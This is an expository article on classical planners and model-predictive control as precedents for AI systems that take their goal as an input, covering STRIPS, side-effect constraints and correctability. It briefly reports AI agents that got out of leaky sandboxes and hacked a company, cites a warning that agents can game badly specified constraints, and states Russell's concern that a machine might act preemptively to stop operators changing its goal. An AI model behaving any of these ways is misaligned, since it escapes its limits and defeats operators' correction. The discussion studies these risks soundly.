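# Classical planners and model-predictive control as precedents for AI systems that take their goal as an input

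## What it means to give a system its goal as an input

A *goal-parameterized system* is an automated system that receives its goal at run time as a separate input and computes what to do from it. Its operator can replace the goal without rebuilding or retraining the system. In satellite navigation, for example, the driver enters an address and the software computes a route. If she changes her mind halfway, she enters another address and the same software computes a new route.

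For decades, engineers have worked with two kinds of systems that take their goal as an input. Classical planners search for a sequence of actions that leads to a stated goal, and some have flown on spacecraft. Model-predictive controllers run industrial plants by repeatedly optimizing the next few moves. People now cite both as precedents when arguing that a more capable AI system would be safe and easy to correct if it also took its goal as an input. How well they support that argument depends on what the two have in common and which of their features made them safe.

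### The shared design

The *state* is a description of how things stand at a given moment, such as the position of a car or the temperature of a room. An *action* is anything the system can do to change the state. The *model* is the system's description of which states are possible and how actions change them; the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun, interviewed by James Manyika of Google in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, boils it down to "state, action, next state". Add a set of limits that the behaviour must respect, and the whole design fits on one line:

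action = F(goal, state, model, limits)

In the navigation unit, the goal is the address, the state is the car's position, the model is the road map with its travel times, and the limits are rules such as "no toll roads". F is the route-finding program, which stays the same from one journey to the next.

Usually more than one route reaches the destination, so the program also needs a way to choose between them. It uses an *objective*, a number assigned to each possible outcome, which it makes as small (or as large) as it can. Here that number is the journey time. Goals and objectives overlap in practice. A planner's goal is typically a condition that is either met or not, while a controller's goal tends to be a target value inside the objective, which measures the distance from that target.

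People were building machines this way long before the present debate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the standard model of AI, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, lists route-finders and robot assembly planners as products of this model, and notes that control theorists, who minimize cost functions, work the same way.

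He also counts systems in which the objective enters at a different point. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. In current AI the policy is usually a *neural network*, a mathematical function with a fixed structure and many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts those parameters until the outputs score well. In its simplest form the result is action = π(state), so the objective shapes the function during training but is not one of its inputs. For example, a chess program might learn by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. If its owner would rather have it play for draws, she has to change the reward and train it again.

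*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) distinguishes learners from solvers. A learner derives its function from data or experience. It is fast once trained, but it can handle new problems only if it has had experience with related ones. A solver computes each answer afresh from a model. It needs no training and accepts any problem that fits its type of model, but someone must supply that model, and the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

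Many systems combine planning at run time with a goal fixed in training. Programs for chess and Go often use a trained network to score possible moves, then search through the promising ones at run time. They compute their moves from a model of the game, but the goal of winning is built into the trained scores. So knowing that a system uses planning is not enough to tell whether its operator can change its goal.

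### Planner, controller, goal-conditioned policy

A *classical planner* takes a starting state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For example, a household moving to another flat must hire a van before loading it, and move the sofa out of the living room before the carpet. If the list states what each action requires and what it changes, the planner returns an order of work that ends with everything in the new flat. If the goal is a different final arrangement, the same planner returns a different order.

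*Model-predictive control*, or MPC, uses a model to optimize a short sequence of future actions, applies the first action and then solves the problem again. Unlike a simple thermostat, which reacts to the current temperature, MPC acts on a forecast. The introductory text *Model Predictive Control* gives the example of a car's speed controller that takes account of the stop signs and traffic lights ahead. In the field study *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), the controller chose the thermostat's *setpoint*, the target value to reach and hold. It typically let the setpoint rise on hot afternoons, when cooling is inefficient, and returned it to the occupants' preference overnight. On two similar days, cooling used 17.7 kWh with MPC and 26.0 kWh without it.

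A *goal-conditioned policy* is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps the current state and a goal directly to an action: action = π(state, goal). The idea goes back at least to work by Kaelbling in 1993, cited in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). The goal may be a state to reach or a phrase in ordinary language. For example, a kitchen robot might receive a photograph of a laid table and try to match it. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) lists uses that include navigating to a set of coordinates, controlling robot arms guided by cameras, and operating computer interfaces. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the aim as a policy that can reach any goal from any starting state.

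All three are goal-parameterized systems, but the goal-conditioned policy does not take a model or limits as inputs. Anything it has learned about how the world works and what it should avoid is stored in its parameters, along with everything else it learned in training.

### Four questions about correction

*Correctability* is the extent to which operators can change a running system's goal, limits or model, or stop it, and have the change take effect. It is tempting to treat this as a single property that a design either has or lacks. The formula suggests four separate questions:

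- Can an operator change the goal?
- Can an operator change the limits?
- Can an operator correct the model?
- Can an operator stop the system?

Each comes with a rider: when does the change take effect?

The air-conditioning study shows that such changes can be routine and need no new kind of controller. The researchers tested their controllers in one house for 60 days, from 10 July to 7 September 2023. The controller worked to reduce cost on 24 days and to limit power on 14, which is a change of goal or of limits depending on how the problem is written. For the power-limiting days, the researchers used a recalibrated model of the building's thermal behaviour. On eight further days, the house went back to control without MPC.

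The same study lost seven days to controller faults, partly because of a badly tuned "comfort price", the number that weighs the occupants' comfort against other costs. An operator can change such a number in seconds, but that doesn't help them find the right value. Being able to correct these values matters because people get them wrong, but it helps only to the extent that people notice the errors.

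How soon a new goal takes effect depends on the system's design. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formulation in which a goal-conditioned policy receives the state and the goal at every time step, so a new goal can change the next action. A planner may already have produced a forty-step plan, in which case a new goal has no effect until someone interrupts that plan and runs the planner again. Correcting an error in the model can take even longer, because someone has to find the error first.

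Stopping differs from the rest because it is not an input to F. A stop command has to act on the system from outside and leave the world in a tolerable condition. Switching off the heating in January, for example, can freeze the pipes. In the house with the air conditioning, another form of control took over when the system left MPC. Such a fallback matters much more in a chemical plant or an aircraft.

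### A guarantee in the model and a fact about the world

Both planners and model-predictive controllers come with guarantees, which account for much of their appeal as precedents. In MPC, engineers write the limits into the optimization problem, so that the solution satisfies them "by construction at each step", in the words of IEEE's *Predictive Control*. This guarantees that the state stays within the limits if the next state always follows from the present state and the action as the model predicts. The mathematics doesn't prove that the model's predictions are correct.

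Suppose a heating controller has a model in which the living room loses half a degree an hour with the heating off. The room is at 20 °C, the lower limit is 19 °C, and the controller plans two hours without heating. In the model, the room ends at exactly 19 °C, since 20 − 0.5 × 2 = 19. Then someone opens a window and the room starts to lose two degrees an hour. It reaches the limit after thirty minutes and is at 18 °C after an hour. The calculation was correct, but it used a rate of heat loss that did not apply with the window open. A controller that measures the temperature and replans every few minutes would catch the drop early, but the radiators would still take time to warm the room.

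*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes a heating controller in an occupied home that took a discomfort budget as an input, measured in kelvin-hours (one kelvin-hour is a shortfall of one degree for one hour). The input worked as intended. With a tight budget, the controller heated often and kept the temperature close to the lower bound. When the budget was doubled, it allowed bigger dips, and the total discomfort ended near the budget. The temperature also fell briefly around the fourth day, but that was because an occupant had opened a window.

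Changing the goal can sometimes reduce the effects of a gap of this kind without closing it. *Protecting residential electrical panels and service through model predictive control* (2024) describes a control system that limited the current drawn by a whole house, partly by switching off the water heater. Four times, the heater was switched off during back-to-back showers and the water fell below 36.6 °C, the researchers' threshold for comfort. The researchers then raised the heater's setpoint to 54.4 °C for two hours in the early morning and two more after noon. Some cold spells still occurred, but the occupants reported no discomfort.

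For more complicated machines, the "if" covers more conditions. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), on robots and other physical systems that plan with a predictive model, requires that the represented state match the real one, that predicted futures obey physics and causality, that the model correctly identify which actions are feasible and safe, and that it not be confidently wrong when conditions shift. For a living room, an engineer can check most of this with a thermometer and enough time. When a language model has written the model of the situation, there may be nothing to check it against. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) notes that realistic applications offer no true model for comparison, and gives this as the reason for its evaluation's design.

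### Why the precedents matter now

Some proposals for advanced AI base their safety claims on explicit objectives and name MPC as the pattern they follow. The most prominent is LeCun's "objective-driven AI", which would plan with a learned model to minimize a task objective together with fixed "guardrail" objectives. LeCun (2022) called the planning procedure "akin to" MPC. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called it "identical" to MPC and said the goal was systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

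Investors are funding work on this idea. LeCun's company AMI Labs announced a seed round of $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion, as the Financial Express reported in *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*. AMI Labs promises systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", and its intended applications include industrial process control, where MPC is long established.

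The literature on AI agents already contains a more modest version of the claim. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists MPC-style replanning as one ingredient of safer planning, but warns that an agent can game badly specified constraints. Early test results are mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guardrails that use a model's predictions to check what a language-model agent is about to do. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Guardrails that constrained the agent's actions gave useful protection in some settings, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and they could reduce the number of tasks completed.

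Russell sees a hazard in the same feature. He argues that a very competent machine could cause a catastrophe if people cannot state completely and correctly what they want, even if it never invents purposes of its own. He adds that such a machine might take preemptive steps to make sure that it achieves its current objective. If those steps kept operators from entering a new goal, the system's ability to accept one would be of little use. LeCun's proposal depends on people being able to write adequate objectives and guardrails. He calls the guardrails "immutable", and if that means even operators cannot change them, the proposal also gives up one of the four kinds of correction, because nobody could repair a faulty guardrail, though nobody could loosen one by mistake either.

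The two men would probably also disagree about an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said in an interview that Forlini (2026) published as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to keep the agents in, and called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right about the sandboxes. If so, the agents had the goal that people gave them, and the equipment around them failed. In the spacecraft and the chemical plants, too, the goal input was only one part of a system that also had engineers, fallback controllers and emergency shutdowns.

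## Classical planners: from a stated goal to a checked plan

A classical planner works with a list of facts and a list of actions, and its answer can be checked by hand, which makes it the easiest goal-parameterized system to inspect. The format comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a program written to plan for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. Researchers still define planning problems in much the same way.

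### Facts, actions and a goal

A STRIPS problem has four parts:

- a set of facts, each of which can be true or false
- the initial state, which lists the facts that are true at the start (all others count as false)
- a set of actions
- a goal, which lists the facts that must be true at the end

Each action has three lists of its own. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must be true before anyone can take the action. Its *add list* contains the facts that the action makes true, and its *delete list* contains the facts that it makes false. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the next state is

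s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Applying an action removes the deleted facts from the state, then adds the new ones. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and the final state contains every goal fact.

An important part of the design was the convention that a fact on neither list keeps its value. In *STRIPS*, a technical note written before the program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) compared the program with an earlier system by Green, which needed a special axiom for everything that an action left unchanged. After each move of the robot, Green's system might have to prove that a box on the other side of the room was still there, whereas STRIPS assumed it. The drawback is that whoever describes an action has to list every change that matters, because the planner will predict that anything omitted stays the same.

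Here is a small problem to follow through. A disk is full. It holds a research paper that exists nowhere else, and a cache of temporary files that nobody would miss. There is also a tape drive for backups. Five facts describe the situation: paper on disk, cache on disk, tape mounted, paper backed up, and space free. At the start only the first two are true. Four actions are available:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
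|---|---|---|---|
| Delete paper | paper on disk | space free | paper on disk |
| Delete cache | cache on disk | space free | cache on disk |
| Mount tape | none | tape mounted | nothing |
| Copy paper | paper on disk, tape mounted | paper backed up | nothing |

The user enters the goal "space free". Deleting the cache is a valid one-step plan, and so is deleting the paper.

Most planners today read such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which separates the general description of the actions from the particular task. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) likewise puts the types of fact and the actions in the domain, and the objects, the initial state and the goal in the task. An operator who wants something else edits the goal in the task and leaves the domain unchanged.

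### How the search uses the goal

A planner could try every sequence of actions until one works, but the number of sequences grows too fast. It needs an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, called a *heuristic*. STRIPS used a theorem prover to check whether the goal already held. If the proof failed, STRIPS treated the unfinished part as the "difference" to be removed and looked for actions that would help remove it.

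Many modern planners get their estimate by solving an easier version of the problem, in which actions never delete anything. One simple form works like this:

1. List every action whose preconditions hold in the current state, and compute the state that each one leads to.
2. Give each fact a cost. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact costs 1 plus the cost of the most expensive precondition of an action that adds it. If several actions add it, take the cheapest.
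3. Estimate the remaining distance from each new state as the cost of its most expensive goal fact.
4. Add the number of actions taken so far, continue from the state with the lowest total, and repeat until a state contains the whole goal.

For the disk, these are the estimates after each possible first action, for two different goals:

| First action | Steps left to "space free" | Steps left to "paper backed up" |
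|---|---|---|
| Delete paper | 0 | impossible |
| Delete cache | 0 | 2 |
| Mount tape | 1 | 1 |

With the goal "space free", both deletions score 0, so the planner does not favor either. An arbitrary detail, such as the order of the actions in the file, may decide whether the paper is deleted. If the user changes the goal to "paper backed up", deleting the paper becomes a dead end, because no action can put it back on the disk. Mounting the tape leaves one step, and copying the paper completes the plan without deleting the cache.

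The program and the actions stayed the same. The planner recalculated every estimate from the new goal, so the old goal no longer affected how it ranked actions. A chess program's trained scores would still favour winning even if the program were given a different goal.

The estimate can be too low but never too high, since ignoring deletions only makes a problem easier. For the joint goal "space free and paper backed up", the method gives 2 at the start, although the shortest plan has three steps. With an estimate that never exceeds the true distance, this kind of search, known as A*, is guaranteed to find a shortest plan. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes optimal planners from the more common "satisficing" ones, which accept any plan that reaches the goal.

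### Guarantees, and a check by a second program

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns reaches the goal in the model. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A search like the one above has both properties, given enough time and memory, because a problem with finitely many facts has finitely many states.

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of facts. Five facts allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Even the shortest plan can be very long. For example, a counter with 20 binary digits takes 1,048,575 steps to get from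 all zeros to all ones.

How long a planner takes depends largely on the problem. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) ran an optimal planner on 1,847 standard test problems from 66 domains, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, and it solved 948. So even if a complete planner is guaranteed to find a plan eventually when one exists, an operator who has just changed the goal has no guarantee of getting it by a given time.

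Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. VAL, a validator that organizers of planning competitions have used, reads the domain, the task and a proposed plan, and replays the plan one step at a time. For "mount tape, copy paper", the check goes as follows:

1. Start with paper on disk and cache on disk.
2. Mounting the tape has no preconditions. Add "tape mounted".
3. Copying the paper needs the paper on disk and the tape mounted. Both are true. Add "paper backed up".
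4. The goal was "paper backed up". It is true, so accept the plan.

If the plan had begun with "copy paper", the validator would have rejected it, because the tape was not yet mounted. The check doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan, so a bug in the heuristic, or even deliberate tampering with the search, cannot get an invalid plan past a correct validator. This strengthens a safety case because engineers can concentrate on examining a small checker instead of a large and complicated search program.

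The validator checks a plan by replaying it, so it can't confirm a planner's report that no plan exists. That takes a separate proof. It also can't catch mistakes in the domain or the goal, because it uses the same ones as the planner. For example, given the goal "space free" and the plan "delete paper", it replays the one step, finds the goal true and accepts the plan.

### What the goal leaves out

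A *side effect* is a change that a plan causes but the goal did not ask for, such as losing the paper or the cache. Of the 32 possible combinations of facts, 16 satisfy the goal "space free", and the planner treats all 16 as equally good. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* expresses the same point as a cost function, which typically assigns a state zero cost if it satisfies the goal and infinite cost if it does not, so losing the paper makes no difference to the cost.

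A longer goal, such as "space free and paper on disk", works here because the planner then has to delete the cache. Pozanco and colleagues point out that this doesn't generally work on larger problems, because nobody can tell in advance which facts can keep their values without making the problem unsolvable. If the disk had held no cache, the longer goal would have had no plan, although the user might have been happy with a copy on tape.

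Planning researchers worried little about this for decades. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise offer a plausible reason in their 2022 position paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. The same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the goal covered the parts of the modelled state that they cared about, and the model contained little that was irrelevant to the goal. They add that standard competition problems assume complete descriptions and complete goals, so a planner can do well on them without its developers ever encountering this issue.

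A hand-written model can also hide a side effect. If nobody included a fact for "vase broken", the robot's plan to cross the room breaks nothing in the model, even if the robot breaks the vase. A longer goal or a better planner doesn't help, because neither can use a fact that the model lacks. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise note that users may also expect a machine to fill the gaps in an instruction with common sense, as another person would. The three researchers expect the problem to grow when systems learn their models from data and users no longer know what the models contain. Some researchers use language models to fill such gaps. For example, *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) adds conditions to a hand-written domain while the robot is planning or acting.

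### Weld and Etzioni's two constraints

The disk example comes from Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*. They imagined a "softbot", or software robot, that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Their other example was a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on the highway. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint to express a small part of that rule in a form a planner can use.

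*Dont-disturb(C)* requires that no action in the plan make C false if C was true at the start. Formally, let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every instance of C,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ

This makes it a *hard constraint*, a limit that no accepted plan may break, even if breaking it would help achieve the goal. It is weaker than "keep C true". If someone's private file is already readable by everyone, a constraint that files stay private doesn't require the softbot to fix that. So a softbot that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, which means that no two of them can contradict each other. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies a stricter constraint, in which a condition must be false throughout the plan. If the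 condition is true at the start, no plan can satisfy the constraint.

*Restore(C)* is weaker because it allows the plan to make C false along the way, as long as C is true again at the end. For example, a softbot that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards.

For dont-disturb, the planner runs a test each time it considers adding an action. It compares every effect of the action with every constraint and works out under what condition the effect would break it. If there is such a condition, the planner has four possible repairs:

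| Repair | When it applies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true in the initial state, so the action does no new damage | Proportional to the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner adds a step to make that condition false | Proportional to the size of the condition |
| Evade | The effect will occur, but an earlier step can make it harmless | The time to work backwards through the action |
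| Refuse | Otherwise, the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way | Constant |

Take the disk again, with the goal "space free" and the constraint

dont-disturb(paper backed up or paper on disk)

The planner considers deleting the paper. That would make "paper on disk" false and break the constraint, because the paper isn't backed up. Disavowing fails because the paper was on the disk at the start. Confronting fails because deletion removes the paper unconditionally. (If it did so only when the wastebasket was switched off, the planner could switch the wastebasket on first.) Evading works if the planner adds "paper backed up" as a subgoal, which leads to the plan "mount tape, copy paper, delete paper". The planner can also refuse the deletion, go back and find "delete cache". Both plans are safe, and a planner that looks for the shortest one deletes the cache.

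Weld and Etzioni wrote their constraint for every file, including the cache, and that changes the answer. No action in the example can back up the cache, so the planner has to refuse to delete it. The only safe way left to free space is to copy the paper to tape and delete it from the disk. The paper is safe, as the constraint requires, but the user now has to fetch it from tape. The worthless cache stays on the disk because nobody told the planner that caches are disposable.

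The test takes little computation. If an action has e separate effects and the constraint contains c basic statements, one test takes time proportional to e × c. How the test changes the rest of the search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which can speed up the search, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop. Weld and Etzioni chose constraints partly because the alternatives looked worse. A numerical measure of harm would turn the task into finding the best plan, and in the worst case the planner would have to examine every plan. Engineering safe reflexes into an agent would mean redoing the work for each new goal and for each user with a different notion of harm. Constraints avoid this because they are given to the planner as input, along with the goal.

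### Which instruction wins

Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the user's goal. If there is no tape or cache, and the only way to free space is to delete the sole copy of the paper, the softbot should refuse the request. They rank restore below the goal because tidiness matters less than doing as asked, so the softbot should carry out a direct order even if it would leave one file uncompressed.

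In the disk example, the difference matters if the user would like the tape drive left empty. As a restore constraint, this requires the planner to unmount the tape once the backup is finished. The model has no action for unmounting, so the planner drops the constraint and leaves the tape in the drive. As a dont-disturb constraint, the same wish forbids mounting the tape, so the paper is never backed up. Somebody has to decide which kind of constraint each wish should be, and a wrong choice either way causes a problem.

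The ranking also determines who can correct what. A user who can only enter goals cannot override a dont-disturb constraint. This helps when the user is careless, but it is frustrating if the constraint is wrong. Only someone with access to the list of constraints can fix it, by editing the planner's input, and the change takes effect the next time the planner runs.

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then adds a cleanup goal for each mess the plan would make and tries to extend the plan to meet these goals. Cleaning can make its own mess, as when wiping a countertop drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner has to test the new actions as well. If it cannot meet a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

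This approach can miss a tidy solution if the first phase reaches the goal in a messy way that the second phase cannot clean up. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied. They think this is because most actions in kitchens and file systems can be undone, and they conjecture that the order in which a planner tackles cleanup goals rarely matters. Under those conditions, the extra work grows only in proportion to the plan's length.

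All of it rests on the usual assumptions of classical planning, which Weld and Etzioni list:

- The softbot has complete and correct information about the initial state.
- Nothing changes unless the softbot changes it.
- Each action is indivisible, and its effects are completely predictable.
- The description of each action lists every fact that it changes.

Each of these assumptions can fail on a real disk. A log may show that a backup succeeded when the tape is blank, or a colleague may overwrite the tape between the copying and the deleting. In both cases the plan satisfies dont-disturb in the model and passes the validator, but the paper is lost. These assumptions are even harder to maintain on a spacecraft, and the planner in NASA's Remote Agent worked alongside software that monitored execution. Weld and Etzioni said the most important open question was how to weaken the static-world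 and complete-information assumptions, and they called their paper "a call to arms".

### Asking the planner to find the harm

The same planner can also check, before anyone runs a plan, whether a forbidden state can be reached. To do this, a user sets the forbidden state as the goal. Any plan the planner finds is a specific sequence of actions that could lead to that state. If it proves that no plan exists, then no sequence of the listed actions leads there from the given initial state.

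Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Task Shielding*, add an automatic repair. In their example, a procedure for approving clients' applications, no application should be both approved and escalated for concerns about the client. The planner finds a plan that reaches this forbidden state by submitting the application, escalating it, and then approving it directly. Their method looks for the smallest set of changes to the actions that makes the state unreachable. It may add preconditions, remove facts from an add list, or put facts on a delete list. They prove that such changes can only reduce the number of plans that reach the forbidden state. Repairs by hand lack that assurance, and Pozanco and colleagues note that a local fix can open another route to the state elsewhere.

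In the disk example, the forbidden state is "paper neither on disk nor backed up". The planner reaches it in one step by deleting the paper, so the repair is to add "paper backed up" to the preconditions of that deletion. Every plan for every goal then satisfies the rule without a special test in the planner.

Some of these repairs make sense only if the organization can change the real process to match. A bank, for example, can start requiring a check on the client before an approval. A precondition on a robot's action is also a real restriction, provided that all the robot's actions go through the planner. But removing "floor wet" from the add list of a robot's mopping action makes the model wrong, because mopping still wets the floor. Proving that a forbidden state is unreachable in the repaired model then doesn't show whether the real floor will stay dry.

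### Counting the damage to others

Dont-disturb protects only what someone thought to name. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) instead has the planner minimize side effects without a list of things to protect, and compares three objectives.

A *fluent-preserving* plan changes as few facts as possible beyond those in the goal (a "fluent" is a fact that can change). A *goal-preserving* plan leaves other agents able to reach as many of their possible goals as it can. A *policy-preserving* plan preserves as many of those agents' existing ways of reaching their goals as it can, so that they don't have to plan again. Someone has to list the possible goals and the ways of reaching them, and can weight the entries by importance or probability.

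Counting changed facts does not help in the disk example. Deleting the paper causes one side effect, and so does deleting the cache. Backing up the paper before deleting it causes three: a mounted tape, a backup, and a paper missing from the disk. An objective that counts changes therefore scores deleting the paper the same as deleting the cache, and scores the backup plan worse than both. The goal-preserving objective does better if its list of goals a person might want later includes "paper backed up". That goal becomes unreachable once the paper is gone, so the planner deletes the cache.

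Klassen and colleagues translated each objective into an ordinary planning problem with costs instead of writing a new planner. In the fluent-preserving version, the translated plan first reaches the original goal, then performs an "end" action, and then has to tick off every remaining fact. Ticking off an unchanged fact costs 0 and ticking off a changed one costs 1, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects. The goal-preserving version saves a copy of the state that the plan has reached, lets each of the other agents try for a goal from there, and restores the copy after each attempt.

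To test the objectives, they chose four domains in which agents can seriously obstruct each other. One was their own "Canadian wildlife" domain, in which a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver and a raccoon cannot enter oily cells, and the truck can clean at most three of them. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes the other three, which were adapted from planning competitions: aircraft transporting people, robots painting floor tiles that nobody can then stand on, and hoists storing crates.

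In six of the ten distinct problems, none of the plans blocked any of the listed goals. The numbers of blocked goals in the other four were:

| Problem | Goals listed | Standard plan | Fewest changed facts | Goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor tiles, a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles, c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage, c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the wildlife problem, the fluent-preserving plan reduced the number of unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In one of the tile problems, it reduced the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left achievable. Making fewer changes is evidently a poor way to reduce harm. The policy-preserving objective was more successful at its own task. Across the ten problems, standard plans broke 40 of the 52 listed ways of reaching a goal, fluent-preserving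 plans broke 33, and policy-preserving plans broke 11.

These are small, hand-built problems, and the planner received the same lists that the researchers used to score it. Klassen and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept and say it is hard to draw conclusions about numbers of side effects, because so much depends on the domain. They also warn that a robot that protects the goals on its list might do more damage to goals left off it.

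Computing time rose sharply, from about half a second per problem for standard planning to between 5 and 164 seconds for the three objectives, not counting the translation. Goal-preserving plans took between 14 and 97 seconds, although with a different planner, because the first one could not handle the translated problem. Adding irrelevant objects to a storage problem, two duplicates of everything except the hoists, increased the time for fluent-preserving planning from 7 seconds to 164 and for the translation from 1 second to 50. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to capture side effects by describing the world in rich detail.

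*Planning with Minimal Disruption*, the 2025 study with the 1,847 test problems, addresses part of this difficulty. Pozanco and colleagues published the final version in conference proceedings in June 2026. They look for plans that change as few facts as possible between the first and last states, counting the changes the goal requires, and balance that number against the cost of the actions. In one example, a truck can deliver two packages in either order with the same number of actions. One order returns the truck to where it started and changes four facts, while the other leaves it elsewhere and changes six.

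They tried two translations. The exact one checks every fact after the plan has reached its goal, as Klassen and colleagues did, and with it the planner solved at most 138 of the 1,847 problems. The approximate one penalizes each action according to how far it departs from the initial state. With it, the planner solved up to 893 problems, close to the 948 solved by ordinary planning, and took hardly any extra time. But the approximate translation also penalizes changes that the plan later undoes, so the planner occasionally returns a more disruptive plan than ordinary planning does.

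Most plans made without regard to side effects were already as undisruptive as possible. The approximate translation improved between 12.5% and 18.5% of them, depending on the weight given to disruption. The exact translation solved fewer problems and improved the plans for between 10% and 37% of those. These results don't establish that side effects are rare, because competition problems were not designed to expose them. Reducing disruption could also raise plan cost substantially. In a satellite problem, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and changed eight facts, while the least disruptive plan had a cost of 12 and changed three.

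Like the fluent-preserving objective, this measure treats all facts alike, so it cannot distinguish between the two deletions on the disk either. Pozanco and colleagues propose, as future work, letting users weight the facts. A single weight would solve the disk problem, but someone would first have to specify that the paper matters more than the cache.

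## Model-predictive control: from an objective and limits to the next action

A classical planner works with lists of facts, while a model-predictive controller works with continuous quantities such as temperatures and flow rates. The controller also replans at every step, so each plan covers only the next few steps.

### The optimization problem

At every step the controller solves a problem of this form:

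minimize ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

subject to

- x(0) = the state just measured
- x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), which is the model
- x(k) and u(k) lie within their limits at every step of the plan
- x(N) lies in the terminal set

Here x(k) is the predicted state k steps ahead, and u(k) is the *input*, the control engineer's word for an action, such as a valve position or a heater's power. N is the *horizon*, the number of steps in the plan. The function ℓ is the *stage cost*, which the controller pays at each step. For a setpoint s, a common choice is

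ℓ(x, u) = q(x − s)² + r(u − uₛ)²

where uₛ is the input that holds the plant at s. The weights q and r determine how much a miss matters compared with the effort of correcting it. The *terminal cost* V stands in for everything that happens after the horizon, and the *terminal set* is a region where the plan has to end. In the basic design the setpoint appears in both the costs and the terminal set.

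If the model is linear, the limits are linear inequalities and the costs are quadratic, the controller's optimization problem is a *quadratic program*. Solvers find the best solution to such problems quickly and reliably, so the controller avoids the exponential search that a classical planner may need.

### One control cycle

The cycle has five steps:

1. Measure the state, or estimate it from whatever the sensors can measure.
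2. Read the current setpoint and limits.
3. Solve the optimization problem for the next N inputs.
4. Apply the first input and discard the others.
5. Wait for the next sampling time and start again.

The textbook *Model Predictive Control* illustrates this with a very simple plant. The next state is x + u, where x is the current state and u is the input, which must lie between −1 and 1. The setpoint is 0, the horizon is two steps, and the problem has no terminal set. The objective to minimize is half the sum of the squares of all the states and inputs. From x = 10, the best plan is to apply −1 twice, which gives predicted states of 9 and 8 and an objective value of ½(10² + 9² + 8² + 1² + 1²) = 123.5. The controller applies the first −1, measures x = 9 and solves the problem again.

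Solving the two-step problem for every possible x gives a simple rule. When x is more than 5/3 from the setpoint, the controller takes a full step towards it; otherwise, it covers 60% of the remaining distance. From x = 1, for example, the plan is to go to 0.4 and then 0.2. But when the controller gets to 0.4, it solves a new two-step problem and goes to 0.16 instead. The plan is therefore only an approximate forecast of what the controller will do, even when the model is perfect. Someone who inspects a classical plan before approving it knows which actions will follow, but someone who inspects an MPC plan knows only the next action.

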